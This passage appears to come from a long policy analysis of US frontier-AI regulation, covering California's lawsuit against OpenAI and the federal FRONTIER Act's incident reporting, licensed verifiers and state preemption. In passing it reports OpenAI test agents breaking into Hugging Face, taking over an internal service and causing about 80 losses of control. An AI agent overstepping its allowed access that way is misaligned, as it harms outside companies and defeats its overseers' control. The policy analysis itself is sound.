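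The choice of law affects how much OpenAI could have to pay. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, here the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). A court might count misleading statements by the number of people they reached, which could make the penalties far larger. The state is also asking for restitution, any profits from the alleged violations and an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, which is probably the greatest threat to a company of its size.

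The nuisance claim is the more unusual of the two. Bonta's office argues that rogue agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). OpenAI can answer that the agents attacked particular companies, that it has shut down the test and the research model, and that a fear of future attacks isn't a present nuisance. The state's best reply is that 80 losses of control look more like a continuing condition than a single accident.

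OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. According to the complaint, however, OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of and answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

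A court will have to decide which description is fair. But four months after the break-in, California was suing partly over information that a near-miss rule would have required OpenAI to send the state within days of each incident.

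## The FRONTIER Act and the dispute over a national rule

On 23 July 2026, six members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925), which would write incident reporting, registration and third-party audits into federal law. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an incident the bill would probably have required the company to report had it been in force. The bill would also stop states from enforcing most of their own rules on the same subjects. This is called preemption, which means that the law of a higher level of government displaces state or local law.

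### From a draft to a bill

The lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June they had released a much broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The 269-page draft also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release.

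Much of the opposition was to preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the part on frontier models and introduced it as a separate bill, with two more members from each party.

The revision also removed some provisions. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the June draft authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, which would have administered the new rules. The July bill gives that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but authorizes no money for it. Fees from developers would cover only the cost of the register. The draft also had whistleblower protections, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier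 AI Goes Federal* notes, and the bill has none.

By early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill since its referral to two House committees. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up that month and add rules on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that had passed a committee had reached the House floor.

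The bill had not become law by December. This Congress ends in early January, after which the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. As Smith (2026) points out in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, which could help a federal standard but may make preemption harder to pass.

### Three sizes of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws, then sorts developers by revenue and by spending on AI development. Both totals cover the previous three years and include affiliates.

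| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | Any | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
| AI spending over three years | Any | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework | No | Yes | Yes |
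| Register and hire a yearly compliance auditor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hire a licensed verifier | No | No | Yes |

The spending test narrows a gap in the state laws, which put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A start-up that had spent $1.5 billion on AI and earned $60 million over three years would be a large developer under the bill but not in California, New York or Illinois. A laboratory with rich investors but no sales would still escape the main duties under the bill and all three state laws.

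The bill would free some companies from having to publish a safety plan. A developer that earned $600 million a year and spent $200 million of it on AI would have to publish one in California. It would not have to under the bill, because its AI spending over three years, $600 million, would fall below the bill's threshold. Since the bill would also displace state duties for developers of every size, this company would no longer have to publish a plan at all.

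The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though a technology that gets cheaper needs lower thresholds over time. If the cost of a given capability falls about 3.5-fold a year, as Bengio and his co-authors estimated in 2024, a company could soon build a model as dangerous as today's for far less than $1 billion. Officials who wanted the rules to cover that model would have to ask Congress to change the law.

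### Model reports, frameworks and incidents

The report that accompanies a new model, which the sponsors call a model card, would contain much the same information as in California. One useful difference is that the bill would require information on each risk assessment made under the framework and its results, while California requires large developers to provide summaries of their assessments. A company that ran twelve assessments under the framework and described nine would have trouble claiming to have complied with the bill.

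The bill also addresses the main criticism of California's law, that it requires developers to have a plan but sets no standard for its quality. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for these plans, known as frameworks, and then review the requirements every year. Officials could, for example, refuse to accept a promise to test "as appropriate". The effect would depend on who wrote the requirements, and a hostile administration could write very weak ones.

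The bill's yearly compliance audit closely follows Illinois's, and developers would likewise choose and pay their own auditors. It would be slightly narrower, checking only whether the developer followed its framework, while the Illinois audit also covers the accuracy of public reports. The bill handles secrecy better, because a developer that redacted a published document would have to send the Under Secretary the full version.

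The bill's biggest improvement is in incident reporting. It drops California's condition that a loss of control or theft of a model's weights must cause death or bodily injury to be reportable. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it knew enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, so its report would have been due by 23 July at the latest.

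It is less clear whether OpenAI would have had to report sooner, because the bill doesn't define "loss of control". Agents took over an internal software service on 26 June, and the next day OpenAI's staff traced the activity to a test. An official could call the takeover a loss of control, but OpenAI could reply that the agents were still inside its systems and that its staff could have stopped the test at any time. The Under Secretary should settle this in a regulation, because the takeover was the kind of warning that developers ought to report.

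Members of the public could also report incidents through the same confidential channel. An engineer at the company could presumably use it too, but the bill wouldn't protect the engineer from being fired. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the act. This would be easy to fix, and the June draft shows the sponsors had already thought about it.

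Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continued would count as a separate one. A company that ignored its framework for a year could owe $365 million. California has the same $1 million limit but no rule on how to count a violation that continues over time.

### The licensed verifiers

The most ambitious part of the bill applies only to very large developers. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a federal license to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough. Unlike the compliance audit, this would be a safety audit, and it would also cover models used only inside the company.

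The Under Secretary would license and oversee the IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, risk measures and staff, and how it would keep its methods current. Officials could consult expert panels before granting or revoking a license. An IVO would be entitled to access the company's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to report at least every six months.

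Supporters like this because Congress wouldn't have to choose the tests. Daniel King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for not writing detailed technical standards into law. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes".

Competition is also the weak point, because the developer would choose its verifier and would naturally prefer a lenient one if several had licenses. The auditors whom factories hired in Gujarat faced the same pressure to be lenient. The bill leaves the rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary, who could perhaps use them to limit how long a verifier may keep one client. It doesn't provide for random assignment of verifiers or a central fund to pay them, two of the changes made in the Gujarat experiment.

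It does have a version of the third change, rechecking. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. A verifier would also lose its license if models it had cleared turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

The rechecks matter because disasters would expose very few bad verifiers. If a verifier wrongly cleared a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of one within ten years would be only about 10% (1 − 0.99^10). Lawsuits would add little pressure, because licensed verifiers would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct had killed or seriously injured someone. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since few organizations would risk bankruptcy to assess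 somebody else's model. But this immunity would leave an office with no budget of its own almost solely responsible for keeping verifiers honest.

### How safe is safe enough

The bill sets the limit on risk that a safety audit needs by requiring precautions good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both. Verifiers would work out how to measure this.

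Read literally, the standard is lenient toward useful models. Suppose developer C's model is worth $2 billion a year to its users and has a 20% chance each year of causing a serious accident that would do $5 billion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, which is less than the benefit, so the model meets the standard. A $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent an expected $500 million of damage a year, but C could meet the standard without it.

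The comparison also combines benefits and harms that fall on different people. C and its customers would get most of the $2 billion, and strangers would bear most of the risk. A better standard would require any safeguard that prevents more expected harm than it costs. It would still rely on estimates that nobody can make well, but a verifier could at least ask which precautions the company had considered and rejected.

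### After an adverse finding

The verifier would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so a company couldn't hide an unfavorable report by dismissing the verifier before officials saw it. If the report recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or planned to do. The verifier would then have a week to give an opinion on whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send this opinion and the main findings to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report.

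These steps don't require the developer to fix the problem. The bill penalizes a company that doesn't hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its report, but lists no penalty for one that submits a complete, timely response saying it will change nothing. The Under Secretary's regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances, and a published finding that a model is unsafe would worry customers and insurers. Still, given how much the bill does to produce such a finding, it should be clearer about what happens afterward.

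The exception is an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found one would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its development and internal use. A first order could last up to 45 days, during which the developer could ask for a hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

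This is close to the power to halt deployment that Bengio, Hinton, Yao and their co-authors proposed in 2024. It may also be broader than it looks, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A Secretary could argue that any model that creates such a chance today presents a "present" risk.

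The bill would also limit federal power by making this procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model mainly because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been in force in June, when the government restricted Anthropic's two most capable models, the Secretary would have had to give preliminary reasons, notify Congress within three days and, for a final order, publish the factual basis. A president could still act on other grounds, such as export control.

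### Which state rules would go

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. California's requirements for frameworks, model reports and incident reports fall within these areas, as does Illinois's audit requirement. The New York and Illinois registers probably do too. The bill would also create a federal register much like New York's.

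The bill doesn't define "new," so California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 aren't new. The sponsors evidently mean to replace those duties, since *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes a uniform standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. A court might need years to decide whether the bill replaces them.

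States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, set conditions for their own purchases and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, so it could probably continue. State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they don't concern disclosures by developers. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal incident reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules.

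Oddly, the three areas don't include a direct ban on dangerous releases. On a plain reading, New York could no longer require a company to describe its safety tests but could bring back the ban on unreasonably risky models that it dropped from the RAISE Act. A developer would argue that such a ban conflicted with the federal scheme, and might win.

The bill's preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's, but it has no end date, while the draft's would have expired after three years. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, the narrowing won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft because it would have barred states from having even light transparency rules. The bill still bars such rules on catastrophic risk, but it now includes a stronger federal replacement.

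The FRONTIER Act might stop states from enforcing their own rules before the matching federal duties begin. The bill gives no separate starting date for preemption, so preemption would presumably begin when the president signed the bill. If that happened on 1 March 2027, the federal channel for incident reports might not open until 28 August, and developers wouldn't need a federal framework, auditor or register entry until 1 March 2028. Very large developers would have a further year after the first verifier with room for clients got its license. Congress could close the gap by adding one sentence that kept each state duty in force until the matching federal duty began.

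### The case for one national standard

According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argues that states shouldn't regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. Someone in Ohio can use a model trained in Texas to attack a hospital in France. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories, which the states lack.

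The sponsors put more weight on cost. Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard to build on", and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, warned of a fifty-state patchwork. So far there are only three main state laws, and legislators in New York and Illinois copied much of theirs from California's. A company can satisfy all three by meeting the shortest deadline and hiring the auditor that Illinois requires. The patchwork argument is stronger as a forecast, because California's officials now want the state to set its own safety standards and supporters of a second RAISE Act want state-licensed auditors. If two states required different tests from different auditors, a lot of scarce expertise could be wasted.

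In his AEI comparison of the three state laws, John Bailey argues for starting with mandated transparency. His argument supports the bill's rules on frameworks, model reports and incidents. It gives less support to the use of verifiers, who would have to judge safety before anyone has agreed on how to measure it.

### The case for letting states go further

Congress could instead make the federal rules a floor, with states free to add to them. Much of the bill's history supports this approach, since its yearly audit comes from Illinois and its register from New York. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes the June draft's verifiers as an expansion of the Illinois audit. If Congress had preempted the states in 2025, its members would have had fewer state laws to copy.

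Early rules also contain mistakes. If Congress had adopted California's law as the only national rule in September 2025, it would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, and no state could have widened the definition of an incident afterwards. The FRONTIER Act has a better definition, but its drafters are no more likely than California's to have foreseen the next kind of incident.

A single national rule also depends on the federal administration to enforce it. The next administration ended Biden's reporting duty on its first day. A statute is harder to remove, but an administration that disliked it could leave the Under Secretary's post empty or never license a verifier, and the duty to hire one would never take effect. Enforcement by state attorneys general helps, but they could enforce only the duties that had taken effect.

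The case for preemption is stronger for some duties than for others. A company that has already written an incident report for the federal government can send it to California at almost no cost, and state officials might notice something federal officials missed. Complying with competing safety standards would cost far more. Congress could reserve verification for the federal government and let states keep requiring incident reports, at least until the federal system had worked for a few years. Restoring June's three-year limit would have a similar effect, because Congress would have to review the results before renewing preemption.

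### Voluntary promises in the meantime

Without a statute, the federal government relies on cooperation, mainly through the optional early access in Trump's June order and the White House agreement on working with outside evaluators.

These arrangements can start quickly, and companies may share more with officials who can't punish them. But the arrangements don't require a developer to show outsiders anything in particular. Under the bill, a verifier would have a legal right to the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November report, and the Under Secretary could demand it too. A company that redacted too much of its public report could be overruled.

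Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge argues that frontier AI needs "real rules, not voluntary guardrails". The record of 2026 mostly supports him, since the companies that volunteered for outside review were rarely the ones the public knew least about. Voluntary work has still been useful preparation. METR's reviews are the closest thing so far to a trial of what the bill's verifiers would do, and they suggest that even a willing company and a skilled reviewer will struggle to agree on how strong the evidence is.

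### Do the rules protect the biggest companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each supported some of the state laws. Critics suspect that leading companies favor regulation because they can afford compliance costs that their rivals can't.

The thresholds don't fit that theory well. A company has to spend $1 billion on AI in three years before the bill's main duties apply, and $10 billion before it needs a verifier. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the sponsors, said the bill covers only a "handful of companies". A start-up below the thresholds that trained a frontier model would need to publish a report with each release and tell officials about serious incidents. A start-up that built products on somebody else's model would usually have no duties.

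Compliance would take up a larger share of spending at the smaller companies covered. Suppose a framework, an audit and the paperwork cost $10 million a year. A developer that had just reached the first threshold would be spending about $333 million a year on AI, so compliance would add 3%. For a company that spent $30 billion a year, it would add 0.03%. Even an extra 3% is unlikely to stop a company that can raise a billion dollars.

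A shortage of verifiers could be a more serious barrier. The largest developers would sign up the first few, and a challenger that later crossed the $10 billion threshold would have only 90 days to find one that could take on another client. The bill requires a yearly federal report on whether there are enough verifiers, but it doesn't give the challenger more time if there aren't. Congress should add an extension and require some safeguard while it lasts, such as a review by the government's own testers.

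Big companies have other reasons to support the bill. It would spare them stricter state laws, and most of them already publish frameworks and model reports. A careful developer would also gain from verification, because outsiders could tell it apart from developer C. Companies can have these motives without wanting to hurt start-ups, but the motives still give legislators a reason to look hardest at the parts of the bill that large developers like best, starting with permanent preemption and a safety standard that a profitable model can easily meet.
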